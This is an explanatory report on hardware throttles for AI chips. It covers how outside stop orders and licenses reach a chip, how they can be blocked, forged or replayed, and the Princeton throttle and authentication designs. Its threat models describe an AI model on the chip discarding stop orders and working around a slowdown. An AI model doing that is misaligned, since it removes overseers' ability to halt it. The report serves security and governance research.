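# Can an outside order to throttle AI chips be intercepted, blocked or forged?

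## How a hardware throttle is set off, and what can go wrong with the order

An accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The best-known kind is the data-center GPU, which companies install by the tens of thousands to train large AI models and run them for customers. Because the largest models need so many of these chips, several engineers and policy researchers have proposed giving each one a throttle. This would be a circuit or a piece of firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs a chip) that slows or stops the chip when an outside authority, such as a regulator, orders it.

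Their reasons differ. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, wants to make stolen and diverted chips useless. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, have in mind governments that need a way to enforce safety rules or an international agreement. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, worry about an AI model that acts against the people running it. Slowing the chip would give people time to investigate.

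Throttles under outside command exist as proposals and prototypes, not as features of the AI chips on sale. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, surveyed twenty hardware mechanisms and classed off-switches and remote disablement as "requires R&D", meaning plausible but without a working prototype. Within a week, Forzani (2026) presented a prototype of a sort in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, which checked a design for such a module inside two small GPU designs, using design code rather than manufactured silicon. NVIDIA, the leading designer of accelerators, says its GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" in a post on its blog by Reber, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

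### Detection, trigger and throttle

Chips already shut themselves down when they overheat. In *'Kill switch'*, a newspaper column of November 2026, Sharma uses this example to distinguish measuring the temperature from acting on it. A sensor on the chip takes the measurement, but a controller or piece of firmware has to compare it with a limit and trigger the shutdown.

Every proposal for throttling AI has the same three parts. Detection is the decision that a throttle should act. The trigger is the message or signal that starts or releases the throttle. The throttle is the part that does the slowing. In an overheating chip, all three are within a few centimeters of silicon and circuit board, and the trigger is a voltage on a wire.

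The chip could in principle also detect dangerous AI behavior itself. Ma and Forzani describe a hardware classifier that would judge what the model is doing and have no outside interface, though they add that it depends on progress in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models. Alternatively, a trusted authority elsewhere could send a trigger to the chip, but they expect both AI models and hostile people to try to intercept or block it. The trigger path is everything the trigger passes through, from the authority's key to the throttle.

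Doing one of these jobs well does not improve the others. Ma and Forzani's simulations show their throttle cutting the speed of some AI calculations by up to 80 percent, and the switch takes a single clock cycle. Those figures describe only what happens once the trigger reaches the throttle, not whether it gets there or whether the authority was right to send it.

NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence tool verifies the identity and location of chips and covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. NVIDIA announced on November 30, 2026 that it would require a certain type of cloud provider outside the United States to use the tool. NVIDIA describes the tool's agent on customers' machines as read-only, so an official who learned from it that a chip was in the wrong country would still have no way to slow that chip down. Sharma found no widely documented case in which NVIDIA, AMD or Intel had acknowledged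 remotely disabling commercial chips over an export violation.

### The path of a stop order

A stop order is an instruction to a running chip to slow down or halt. For example, an authority that decides to hold one accelerator to an eighth of its normal speed might write *chip 7714, one-eighth speed, order number 42*.

An order to throttle is intercepted when someone reads or seizes it on its way, blocked when it is kept from arriving, and delayed when it arrives later than the authority intended. A forged order is either invented or a genuine one with altered contents. A replayed order is an old, genuine one sent again. These problems are not specific to AI. *Security Considerations Guidelines* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003), a reference document for people who write internet standards, lists replay, insertion, deletion and modification among the active attacks on messages in transit. Some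 of these problems can also occur without an attacker, because networks reorder, delay and repeat messages in normal operation, according to an older standard for managing network equipment remotely (copy kept by Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia).

The path starts at the authority's key, the secret number it uses to approve messages. A thief who copies the key doesn't need to attack anything further along, because messages made with it will pass every later check. If an attacker destroys the key instead, the authority can't send any messages. Petrie lists both threats. The countermeasures include backups in several places, tamper-resistant devices for holding keys, and a rule that several parties must cooperate to sign a message.

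From there the order crosses a network. Whoever runs the equipment at the edge of the data center can copy, hold or drop it, and some data centers have no outside connection. Without a cryptographic check, forging is easy here too. An early draft by Rescorla and Korver notes that an attacker can easily change the meaning of a paper letter by adding marks or shortening the page, but that tampering with a digital message is even easier. Because all its bits look alike, an attacker can copy the convenient parts and add others without the recipient noticing.

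The host computer, the server that contains the accelerator, comes next. Its operating system and drivers normally handle the traffic to and from the chip, and the chip's owner administers them. An AI model may also gain access to them, since Ma and Forzani note that people now let AI agents run commands, start processes and change files on the machines they work on. The hardware does not always isolate the host from the chip either. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes a flaw in graphics cards that can lead to takeover of the whole system. A careful design therefore assumes that an adversary on the host can read, delay, drop or repeat any message.

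If software on the host verifies the order and then passes a bare instruction to the chip, an adversary who controls the host can forge that instruction. If the chip verifies the order itself, the adversary can only interfere with delivery. Petrie draws the trust boundary around each small checking circuit and treats everything outside it as untrusted, so the parts that only carry messages need much less protection.

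In many designs, the order next reaches firmware, which either relays it to a checking circuit or checks it itself. If the firmware does the checking, an altered version could accept a forged order or ignore a genuine one. Modern accelerators use secure boot, which blocks firmware that lacks the manufacturer's signature. Ansari cautions that the protections on chips such as NVIDIA's H100 were meant for cloud machines shared by several customers, and do not protect the GPU's own operation against physical attack.

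Cryptography usually does not protect the last part of the order's path, the connection from the checking circuit to the throttle. This connection carries a plain signal to act or not act. An adversary with laboratory equipment can try to cut it or induce a fault at the moment of the check. Defending it depends on physical construction, such as placing the checking circuit right beside the logic it controls.

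### What signatures, counters and nonces prove

Suppose the authority protects order number 42 with a digital signature. The authority holds a private key, and the chip holds the matching public key. The authority uses the private key to compute a signature from the text of the order, then attaches it to the order. The chip uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text. If somebody changes 7714 to 7715, or one-eighth speed to full speed, the check fails. Petrie prefers this method because an attacker who reads the public key off the chip can't use it to sign orders.

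Shared-key authentication also verifies orders, but it uses a single secret that both the authority and the chip hold. The authority computes a short tag from the order and the secret, and the chip repeats the computation and compares the results. The circuits can be smaller, and the method does not depend on the mathematical problems that quantum computers might be able to solve. However, an attacker who extracts the secret from a chip can forge valid orders for every chip that shares it. Giving each chip a different secret limits the damage to the chip whose secret is stolen. Forzani's prototype uses shared-key authentication, and Petrie suggests a shared-key variant as an addition to signatures.

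Neither tool stops replay, since a recording of a genuine order has a genuine signature, so each order also carries a number. The chip stores the number of the last order it accepted and accepts only higher ones. If the stored number is 41, the chip accepts order 42, stores 42, and rejects a second copy. The stored number has to survive a loss of power, or the owner could restart the chip and reuse old messages. The message should also name the chip, because otherwise one genuine order would work on thousands of chips.

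A nonce, a number used once, gives a stronger guarantee than a counter. The chip generates a random number and sends it to the authority, which includes it in its signed reply. With 128 random bits there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities, so no old reply will match by chance, and the authority must have signed a matching reply after the chip made its request. With a counter, an adversary could hold order 42 for three weeks and then let it through, and the chip would still accept it if no higher number had arrived in the meantime. To prevent this, the order would need an expiry date and the chip would need a clock that its owner cannot set.

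All these checks work only on a message that has arrived. If someone blocks order 42 at the edge of the data center, the chip's stored number stays at 41, as it would if the authority had never issued the order, so no circuit on the chip can detect the loss. If order 43 gets through later, the gap in the numbering shows that an order went missing, but an adversary who can block one order can usually block the next.

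The authority could require the chip to return a receipt, a signed statement about its own state (an attestation). A receipt that arrives is good evidence of that state. If none arrives, the authority cannot tell whether the order or the receipt was lost. It may then send inspectors or have the power cut, but the missing receipt does not itself slow the chip. Sending the order by several routes helps against accidents and makes blocking harder, but every route ends at the same chip, in a building where the owner controls the cables and the walls. Hiding the order in ordinary traffic would force an adversary to block far more than one message. Forzani tried this by concealing orders in everyday sentences, but statistical analysis could pick the sentences out.

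Nonces do not prevent an adversary from blocking a stop order either. Suppose the chip sends a fresh nonce every hour and the authority returns a signed "continue" or "stop". An adversary on the network path can drop the "stop" replies, or drop all replies if encryption makes the two look alike. The chip will keep running if it is designed to do so when no reply arrives. If it is instead designed to stop when no reply arrives, the scheme becomes a license rather than a stop order.

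### What the chip does when no message arrives

A license is an authenticated digital message that lets a chip do a set amount of work. A meter deducts the work done from the chip's remaining allowance, and the chip stops at zero unless a new license has arrived. O'Gara and colleagues describe this arrangement as a license, a meter and a throttling action. Detection happens wherever officials decide whether to renew the license.

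Stop orders and licenses use nearly the same cryptography, but a chip that receives no valid message keeps running under stop orders and halts under licenses. Petrie chose licenses for this reason, arguing that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded, disconnected chips in unknown places. The choice also determines what an attack does. Blocking messages keeps a chip running under stop orders but halts it under licenses, and forging them has the opposite effect.

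| Attack | Stop order | License |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | The chip stays at full speed. This harms the authority and the people it is trying to protect. | The chip halts when its allowance runs out. This harms a lawful owner and the owner's customers. |
| Forging | The chip slows or halts though no authority decided that it should. This is sabotage of the owner. | The chip runs without approval. This harms the authority. |
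| Replay | An old stop order halts the chip again, harming the owner. An old release order frees a halted chip, harming the authority. | One license pays for the same work over and over. This harms the authority. |

Blocking deserves the most attention because it is easy. A forger has to steal a key or find a flaw in the check, but a blocker only needs access to the path the order travels, which the person holding the chip already has. Blocking a stop order helps that person, but if the chip runs on licenses, cutting the connection only makes the allowance end sooner. Restarting the chip could also defeat a stop order, by erasing it if the chip had not stored it permanently. A restart gains the holder nothing in Petrie's design, where the allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on.

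Licensing can halt the chips of users who have done nothing wrong. Under stop orders, an outsider who wants to halt someone else's chips has to forge a message, but under licensing the outsider only has to cut off communications for long enough. Petrie lists this as a threat and proposes licenses that last for days, along with backup channels such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. But longer licenses also make the authority slower to stop a chip. Suppose a license allows seven days of work at full speed (an illustrative figure, not Petrie's). If the authority changes its mind just after issuing it, the chip can still run for a week at full speed, or for two weeks at half use, because the license limits the amount of work, not the number of days.

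O'Gara and colleagues allow for chips that drop to reduced capacity, rather than shut off, when a license expires. Ansari cites a RAND proposal in which they fall to 1 percent of their performance. Letting chips keep more performance would reduce the damage an outage does to a lawful owner, but it would also make a smuggled chip more useful.

The effects of losing the authority's key also differ between licensing and stop orders. Petrie warns that if all copies of a licensing key are destroyed, the chips are permanently disabled. If the key for stop orders were lost, the authority could no longer halt chips that were running, and chips it had already halted would stay halted because nobody could sign their release.

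Reber objects to kill switches largely because an attacker could forge the order. He calls them a gift to hackers and hostile actors, and points out that NVIDIA's GPUs are used in CT scanners and air-traffic radar as well as in AI data centers. The objection is serious for stop orders. Authentication would limit the danger to theft of the key, but a single stolen key might then halt a great many chips at once. Licenses that must be renewed remove the risk of a forged halt, but an attacker could block the renewal instead. Petrie accepts the point as a design requirement that the security circuits must not become a means of preventing legitimate use. Reber's complaint about secret controls applies less to published designs, because buyers would know that the throttle was there and what set it off.

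### Who might attack the trigger path

The most immediate adversary is the chip's owner, who controls the network connection, the host computer and the power supply. Chip security has mostly protected users from outsiders, but O'Gara and colleagues stress that enforcing rules on AI chips means the users themselves may be the attackers. How far an owner would go depends partly on the fear of being caught. O'Gara and colleagues borrow a scale that runs from attackers who spend little and dread discovery, through those who spend heavily but in secret, to those who attack openly. A missing receipt is a real threat to a cloud company that could lose its reputation and license, but it matters little to an owner who doesn't mind being caught.

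Thieves and smugglers have all the owner's physical access and no reason to keep the chip connected. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes advanced chips repeatedly ending up in China after companies sell them legally abroad. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that authorities believe billions of dollars' worth of restricted accelerators have reached Chinese buyers through third parties. Stop orders are close to useless against disconnected chips. A license requirement still works if the authority can recognize a request from a stolen chip and refuse it. Petrie mainly considers an opponent of this kind, a secret project with a billion dollars to spend on unlocking chips. The aim is to prevent unauthorized use of 10,000 or more chips, so a few escapes would not count as failure.

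States might resist a throttle on their own chips or try to trigger one on a rival's. They can afford laboratories that edit circuits, although Ansari considers it implausible that even a state would do this to thousands of chips one by one, and worries more about a hidden flaw introduced during design or manufacture. To halt another country's accelerators, a state might forge stop orders or cut off licenses. A state may also regard the authority that issues the orders as its adversary, in which case even an authentic stop order would be an attack. In late July 2025, according to heise online's *Nvidia working on tracking function for AI chips against smuggling*, China accused NVIDIA of building tracking and remote shutdown into its chips, which the company denied.

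The remaining adversary is the AI model running on the chip. Ma and Forzani assume that it may control software on the host, including parts of the operating system, and may act alone or with a person who has physical access, but that neither can alter the throttle's circuits. Such a model could discard a stop order before it reached the chip, but could not forge a license without the key. With this adversary, unlike the others, the owner may want the order to arrive, and can then help the authority by providing a route to the chip that avoids software the model can reach.

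## Princeton's dynamic throttle and the outside order it assumes

A stop order is useful only if the chip has a part that can carry it out. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and their Princeton colleagues Malek and Wentzlaff published a detailed design for such a part. They compared ten ways of restricting a GPU's memory system, chose four, and designed a small circuit for each. They tested the circuits in a simulator set up to resemble NVIDIA's A100, a data-center GPU from 2020, but did not build a chip. They assume a trigger will arrive and say much less about how it reaches the chip.

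### How the four controls slow a language model

A language model first reads the whole prompt at once (prefill), then writes the answer one token, a word or part of a word, at a time (decode). The two phases strain different parts of the chip, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Prefill multiplies large matrices and reuses the same data many times, so its speed depends mainly on the arithmetic units. In decode, the chip has to reload the model's weights for each token, which leaves the arithmetic units idle much of the time.

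The first control shrinks the second-level cache, fast memory that all the chip's cores share. The cache holds recently used data so that the cores don't have to fetch it again from the slower main memory. The A100 has 40 megabytes of this cache, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*. Each piece of data can go into any of 16 slots, and the control's deepest setting closes 14 of them to new data. That leaves the equivalent of 5 megabytes (calculated here from these figures, not by the team). The large blocks of data that prefill reuses no longer fit, so the chip has to keep fetching them from main memory. Decode hardly slows, because it reuses so little data.

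Adding cache latency has the opposite effect, slowing decode more than prefill. A circuit delays each cache request by up to 1,600 clock cycles. This makes little difference during prefill because the chip has plenty of other work to do while it waits. It has much less during decode, so the cores stall.

The third control makes the cache return data at most once every few cycles. This mostly deprives the matrix-multiplication units of data, which slows prefill. The fourth acts on shared memory, a small scratchpad inside each core. A core can normally reach all 32 of its banks in the same cycle, and the control cuts that to four. This idea comes from *The AI Kill Switch* (Malek, 2026), a Princeton senior thesis that also includes circuit design code for it.

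The table shows the simulated loss of speed at the strongest throttle setting, which cuts a resource to one-eighth of its normal level or makes latency eight times as long. The times in microseconds are calculated from the team's cycle counts at the A100's top clock speed of 1,410 MHz.

| Control | Loss in prefill | Loss in decode | Time for prefill to settle at the new speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | about 80,000 cycles (57 microseconds) |
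| Cache latency | 3% | 80% | no figure |
| Cache response rate | 66% | 19% | 5,000 to 7,000 cycles (3.5 to 5 microseconds) |
| Shared-memory ports | 63% | 17% | about 5,000 cycles (3.5 microseconds) |

These results differ from what Ma first expected. In an earlier post on the blog haiyuem, Ma named memory bandwidth as the resource that AI programs depend on most. In the simulations, narrowing the connection to main memory reduced prefill performance by only 34 percent and decode performance by 51 percent, and the team did not select this method.

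### What an order would have to specify

The example order in the previous section told chip 7714 to run at one-eighth speed, but cutting a resource to one-eighth does not slow the chip to one-eighth speed. In the simulations, none of the four controls alone cut speed below a fifth of the original, an 80 percent loss. Using two at once might slow the chip further, but in most of the pairs the team tried, the second control added little once the first had created a bottleneck. In prefill, the pairs that clearly reinforced each other combined a smaller cache with slower main memory, and the team designed no circuit for slowing main memory.

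An order that names the wrong control would barely slow some machines. *HyPAIC* (2026) notes that data centers commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines. If the authority sends a cache-size order to a machine that does only decode, the machine loses 3 percent of its speed. The choice of control also matters on a machine that does both. If a request normally spends a tenth of its time in prefill and the rest in decode (an illustrative split), the simulated losses imply that the cache-size control alone would slow the request by about 30 percent and the latency control alone by about 78 percent.

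The balance seems to be shifting toward decode. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that reasoning workloads, in which a model writes long intermediate steps, spend a larger share of their time in decode. How well each control works also depends on how many tokens a chip processes together. In the Princeton simulations, the latency control worked best on small batches and the other three on large ones, with the crossover between 512 and 1,024 tokens.

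The authority therefore needs either up-to-date knowledge of what each machine is doing or a standard order that sets several controls at once. A standard order seems safer, because the owner or the model could misreport the workload. Slowing only the clock of the chip's internal network would be simpler. In the simulations, that change alone cut prefill performance by 87 percent and decode performance by 59 percent. Ma and Forzani call it a reasonable option, but it slows all data movement on the chip.

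Speed falls fairly evenly as the latency or response-rate control tightens, so an authority could ask for half speed and expect to get close to it. Intermediate speeds are also harder to set with the cache-size control, which has little effect until the cache is too small to hold the data.

### Effects on other programs, and the limits of the simulations

Ma writes in a blog post that these controls are preferable to a power switch because a switch would also stop everything else running on the chip. To test whether the controls spare other work, the team applied each one to six ordinary GPU programs from NVIDIA's published samples, covering scientific computing, format conversion and graphics. The three cache controls slowed these programs far less than they slowed the language model. So did the shared-memory control, except on a scientific program called FDTD3d, which also relies on shared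 memory. By contrast, switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything together.

Reber worries that forged orders could reach GPUs in CT scanners and air-traffic radar. A forged order to tighten one of these controls would probably harm such a machine less than a forged order to halt. But six sample programs at their default settings are weak evidence for this, and none of them is a medical or radar system. The cache controls act on the whole chip, so if several customers share it, an order aimed at one customer's language model would also slow the others' language models. The shared-memory control can act on only some cores.

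To produce estimates for complete models, the team simulated the main operations in DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3-70B and Mixtral-8x7B and added up the running times. They used a real A100 only to check that the operations they had chosen for close study were typical. The overall pattern was the same for all three models, which is reassuring, though all the results came from the same simulator.

Some evidence from real chips supports the account of prefill as limited by arithmetic and decode by memory. NVIDIA's GeForce consumer cards have a built-in limit that halves the speed of certain AI arithmetic. Modders removed it this year on several generations of cards, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked*. On one generation, prefill became 14 to 36 percent faster while decode stayed about the same. These results do not test the four controls, which restrict other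 parts of the chip.

The 80 percent figure for decode may not hold for very long texts. Added latency slowed attention, the step in which a model refers back to earlier text, much less than it slowed the rest of decode. This made little difference overall because attention took only a small share of the running time in the simulations, which used texts of at most 4,096 tokens. But attention time grows in proportion to the length of the text. An AI agent that has been working for hours may have accumulated far more text than that, and the latency control would probably slow it less.

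The simulations also leave out training. Ma's post argues that the danger is mainly in inference, the running of a finished model, because that is when people give it tools that act on the outside world. That reasoning makes sense for an emergency stop, but a government that wanted to enforce a limit on training would need separate measurements.

### How fast the throttle acts

Each control changes level in a single clock cycle, or 0.7 nanoseconds at 1,410 MHz. The effect on speed takes longer to appear. It takes longest for cache size, because data already in the closed slots remain usable until something replaces them. Ma and Forzani measured about 80,000 cycles for cache size, which they convert to about 50 milliseconds. At their stated clock speed, 80,000 cycles last about 57 microseconds, roughly a thousand times less, so "milliseconds" is probably a misprint for "microseconds". They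 give no settling time for the latency control, whose delays accumulate toward the end of each operation instead of causing a steady drop in speed.

The correction makes the throttle look better but changes little in practice, because deciding to send an order and delivering it take much longer than throttling the chip. Checking the order adds almost no delay, since the circuit in Forzani's thesis authenticates a trigger in about 1,376 cycles, or about one microsecond at the A100's clock speed. But an order that takes 10 milliseconds to cross a network (an illustrative figure) uses up about 14 million cycles, some 176 times as many as the slowest control needs to settle. An official who takes an hour to decide adds about five trillion cycles. A faster throttle would not noticeably shorten the time between a dangerous act and the slowdown unless the chip itself detected the act.

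### On-chip detection or an outside trigger

Ma and Forzani separate detection from the throttle, so either an on-chip classifier or an outside authority could trigger the same four circuits. In either case, the trigger path must lie within the throttle's trust domain, the parts of the system that the design assumes an adversary cannot tamper with.

An on-chip classifier meets that condition easily. Its signal would reach the throttle through a short connection in the silicon, so there would be no network link to cut or message to forge. It would still work on a disconnected chip, and it could act within microseconds. If such a classifier existed and were accurate, it would be the better choice against an AI model that had taken over its host computer.

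No one yet knows how to build it, however, and progress in interpretability may not be enough. A large model usually runs across many chips, each of which handles only part of the calculation, so a classifier might have to judge the model's behavior from a fragment. Ansari also says that chips take years to design and manufacture, and that new accelerators take longer still to displace old ones. A classifier with no outside interface would therefore face models that did not exist when engineers designed it. The manufacturer could add a way to update the classifier, but this would itself be an outside interface, and an attacker could try to forge or block the updates.

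A sealed classifier's mistakes would also be hard to correct. If it wrongly slowed a hospital's chip, nobody could send an order to lift the throttle. The classifier couldn't enforce an export rule either, because a smuggled chip and a lawful one may run the same model.

An outside authority can weigh evidence that no single chip has, such as reports from other data centers or a court's decision, and can reverse an order that turns out to be wrong. Engineers could also build the necessary parts with existing methods. GPUs already respond to one kind of outside trigger. NVIDIA's documentation page *NvmlClocksEventReasons* lists a "power brake" that cuts the speed of the chip's cores by half or more when, for example, the server's power supply sends a signal. This is easier than letting an outside authority slow a chip against its owner's wishes, because the signal comes from equipment in the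 same server and the owner wants the brake to work.

Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disablement is political, because many states would not accept one authority holding so much power over their chips. For stop orders, delivery is at least as serious a problem. For example, an outside order might travel through the small computers that data centers use to manage servers remotely. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* reports that the security firm Eclypsium showed how access to such hardware could let an attacker change an AI model's answers, though only with certain security settings turned off.

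Ma and Forzani require cryptographic validation of an outside trigger. If the chip does the checking, the network and the host need not be trusted to prevent forgery, but they must still be trusted to deliver the order. Cryptography alone therefore cannot meet the requirement that the whole path of an outside stop order be trusted.

For validation, the Princeton paper cites Petrie, whose chips stop when no valid license arrives. If a designer adopted Petrie's cryptography but not that rule, the chip would recognize genuine stop orders but run at full speed whenever somebody intercepted them.

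### When the order never arrives

Ma and Forzani do not say what the chip should do in that case. Every run in their simulations starts with the chip's full resources, and the cut comes later. A chip built to behave the same way would run at full speed if it received no order.

The same circuits could also work the opposite way, with the chip starting at the deepest cut and a license lifting the restriction for a set amount of work. If someone blocked the license, the chip would run language models at about a fifth of their normal speed, provided that the default setting tightened controls for both phases. Most other programs would slow down less, if the selectivity results hold up. But a thief would need only five such chips to do roughly the work of one unrestricted chip, ignoring the overhead of coordinating them. Under the RAND proposal's limit of 1 percent, the thief would need a hundred.

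A chip could also combine its own detector with outside orders. The detector could slow the chip as soon as something looked wrong, and only a signed release from the authority could restore full speed. Blocking messages would then prolong the slowdown instead of preventing it. This would suit a detector that raises false alarms, since people could correct them, but a detector that missed the danger would not slow the chip.

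### Can anyone get around the throttle?

Ma and Forzani argue that software cannot override the throttle because the controls are not exposed to it, so a model that notices the slowdown has no setting to change. The model could try to rewrite its own code to suit the reduced resources, but they expect this to gain little because the code libraries they used already adjust how work is divided. It could also switch to a smaller model, which they count as success because a smaller model is less capable.

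The first argument is sound for the circuits as drawn, but whatever selects the throttle's level must still receive a signal. The modders removed the GeForce limit with a firmware exploit, which shows the danger of routing that signal through firmware. A checking circuit wired directly to the throttle would avoid this danger, but the July design does not include that connection.

Their second argument is plausible but untested. The team did not give an AI model a throttled chip and ask it to recover the lost speed, and coding agents are now good enough to make that experiment worthwhile. With smaller models, the slowdown may not prevent harm if the harmful task is easy or the model has time to spare. A job that took one hour at full speed would take five at one-fifth speed, which helps if somebody uses the extra four hours to investigate or cut the power.

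Physical access is the weakest point in the threat model, which allows for an accomplice at the machine but not for changes to the chip. In a blog post, Ma calls it nearly impossible for malicious individuals to change hardware, and assumes secure manufacturing. According to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, a researcher with physical access and some help from an AI model re-enabled memory and processing units that NVIDIA had disabled at the factory, on a card that uses the same silicon design as the A100. Those were permanent factory settings rather than a throttle that changes while the chip runs, and each card took between one and 48 hours. The case does not prove that the Princeton circuits would fail, but it shows that Ma's assumption about hardware changes is too strong for a single determined person. The assumption may still hold for a company trying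 to unlock ten thousand chips in secret.

An accomplice in the building could stop the order by unplugging a network cable, without altering anything. The threat model as written includes this attack. Blocking even some of the orders helps the adversary considerably. If an authority orders 1,000 chips to one-fifth speed and all of them comply, they do the work of 200 chips at full speed. If an accomplice keeps the order from 100 of them, the group does the work of 280, or 40 percent more, assuming the chips can divide the work freely.

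## A GPU kill switch that checks each order on the chip

The Princeton team's July design has no circuit that receives an order and checks whether it is genuine. Team member Joseph Forzani had already built such a circuit for an undergraduate thesis dated April 13, 2026. Forzani chose hardware because software safeguards run in the same layer as the AI models they restrain, so a capable enough model could get around them.

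The thesis's abstract outlines how an order works. A trusted monitor outside the chip acts as the authority and issues a 64-byte message. A module on the chip scans data on its way to memory, picks out the message, and checks it with a stored secret key and a replay counter. If the message passes, the module disables or throttles the chip's computing.

### Listening for orders in the memory traffic

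A GPU usually writes data to a cache first, and the data later cross a set of wires, called a bus, to main memory. Forzani's module monitors this bus. It has no software interface, so neither the operating system nor the AI model can detect it or switch it off. It needs no network port of its own, because anything that can write to the GPU's memory can deliver an order. Whatever delivers the order need not be trustworthy, since a forged order will fail the check.

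Listening in this way could delay the order, because a cache may hold new data for a while before passing them on. The module also has to pick out possible orders from everything else the chip writes, and it cannot run the full check on all of it. One check takes 1,376 clock cycles, so even if only one 64-byte block crossed the bus per cycle (an illustrative rate), 1,376 blocks would go by during a single check. The module would therefore need a quick first test, such as looking for a fixed marker, but the abstract does not describe one. If the test relied on a marker, software that could imitate it might keep the module busy checking fake orders while a genuine one went past.

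### How authenticated encryption works

The messages use ChaCha20-Poly1305, a standard form of authenticated encryption, which hides a message's contents and lets the recipient detect any change to them. *ChaCha20 and Poly1305 for IETF Protocols* (Nir and Langley, 2018) specifies that the sender and recipient share a 256-bit key and that the sender uses a new 96-bit nonce for each message. ChaCha20 turns the key and nonce into a stream of random-looking bits, which the sender combines with the text to encrypt it.

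ChaCha20 also produces a one-time key for Poly1305, which computes the tag that proves the message is genuine. Poly1305 cuts the scrambled message into 16-byte pieces and adds each to a running total. After each addition, it multiplies the total by one half of the key and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number. At the end, it adds the other half of the key and takes the last 128 bits of the result as the tag. The chip recomputes this tag and compares it with the one it received.

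Nir and Langley put a forger's chance of success at *n* in 2¹⁰² for a message of 16*n* bytes. For a 64-byte message, that is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰ (calculated here). At a million attempts per second, a forger would need, on average, about 40 quadrillion years.

These odds depend on the sender never using a nonce twice with the same key. If it does, both messages get the same one-time key and the same stream of bits, which reveals how their texts differ and weakens the protection against forgery. Nir and Langley recommend a counter as a source of nonces, so the order number could also serve as the nonce. If the authority then restored its records from an old backup and issued a second order 42, the chip would reject it as a repeat, and an eavesdropper would have two messages with the same nonce. Because the sender chooses this nonce, it does not show that the message is recent,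 whereas a nonce chosen by the chip would.

GPUs already use similar methods. Since the Hopper generation, NVIDIA's data-center chips have used authenticated encryption for confidential computing, which protects customers' data from whoever runs the machine. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines that system.

Encryption also hides whether an order throttles the chip or releases it, which makes it harder to block only the unwelcome ones. The IETF's *Attacks on CoAP* (2022), a draft about a protocol for controlling small devices, warns that selective blocking remains possible because network addresses and message lengths stay visible. If every order is 64 bytes long, the length does not reveal what an order does but may help an adversary recognize that a message is an order. Forzani's disguised messages did not solve this, because decoding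 them was detectable too.

### Replay and the on-off switch

The replay counter, which stops a recorded order from working a second time, matters especially in Forzani's design because the same kind of message turns the throttle on and off. Without the counter, an owner could record the order that slowed a chip and send it again to restore full speed. This would not work if stop and release orders were different messages.

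The counter does not help when an order goes missing. Suppose the authority throttles a chip with order 42 and later sends order 43 to release it, but somebody blocks order 43 and the chip stays slow. When a new danger appears, the authority thinks the chip is running at full speed and sends order 44 to throttle it. Order 44 is genuine and newer than 42, so the chip accepts it and switches back to full speed.

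The IETF draft describes the same uncertainty using a door lock: if an attacker blocks a command, the sender no longer knows whether the door is locked. Orders that state the desired setting, such as "one-eighth speed", would prevent the mix-up, because order 44 would have the right effect whatever had happened to order 43. A 64-byte message has room for this. If it carries its own nonce and tag, which take up 28 bytes, 36 bytes remain for the instruction. The abstract does not specify how Forzani divides the bytes. An attacker could still delay a numbered order, a problem that a later version of the IETF draft also describes.

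The counter also has to keep its value through a restart. Petrie suggests storing license counts in antifuses, tiny links that can each be changed only once, and estimates that daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 of them. Stop orders should be much rarer, so a few hundred might be enough. But changing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the checking circuit, and Petrie notes that an attacker might disable the source. A chip should reject any license it cannot record, but if it treated stop orders the same way, an attacker could block them all by disabling the voltage. It would be safer for the chip to throttle itself before recording a stop order, and to require a successful record only before a release.

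### What the tests covered

In the two GPU designs that Forzani used for testing, TinyGPU and VortexGPU, the module accepted genuine messages, rejected replays and toggled correctly.

Vortex is an open-source GPU that researchers can modify and simulate. *Design-Space Exploration of Post-Quantum Cryptography Acceleration on an Open-Source RISC-V GPGPU* (2026), for example, uses it to test cryptographic circuits. TinyGPU is probably tiny-gpu, which the software catalog Ecosyste.ms lists as a design for learning how GPUs work. Its developer says GPU makers keep the low-level details of modern chips secret, so students mostly have to test on something simpler.

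These results are good evidence that the logic works as Forzani intended. They don't cover physical tampering, which can only be tested on a manufactured chip. Moving the module to a data-center GPU would also raise new problems. The A100 that Ma and Forzani later simulated has 40 cache banks. A circuit listening beside one bank might miss an order that left through another, so the chip would need either many such circuits or a fixed place for orders to arrive.

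The module would occupy less than one millionth of a GPU's area. This must refer to a full-size commercial chip, because a circuit like this would take up a larger share of a teaching design. For scale, one millionth of the 80 billion transistors in NVIDIA's H100 is 80,000.

Vortex would be a natural place to connect the module to the throttle, because the team adapted its shared-memory throttle from Vortex's own circuits.

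### A secret key or a public key

A chip that stores a secret key can check orders quickly. Figures for both kinds of check are available for Caliptra, a security block that AMD, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and others develop together. The CHIPS Alliance publishes Caliptra's specification, and its first version is already in commercial data-center chips, according to Saarinen's *Why 'Adams Bridge' Leaks*. *WEPWAWET-CORE* (2026), a design for aircraft electronics, adds a figure for ML-DSA, a digital signature meant to withstand quantum computers.

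| Check | Key on the chip | Clock cycles | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forzani's module (ChaCha20-Poly1305) | Secret | 1,376 | 1 microsecond at 1,410 MHz |
| Caliptra (HMAC, short message) | Secret | 310 | 0.8 microseconds at 400 MHz |
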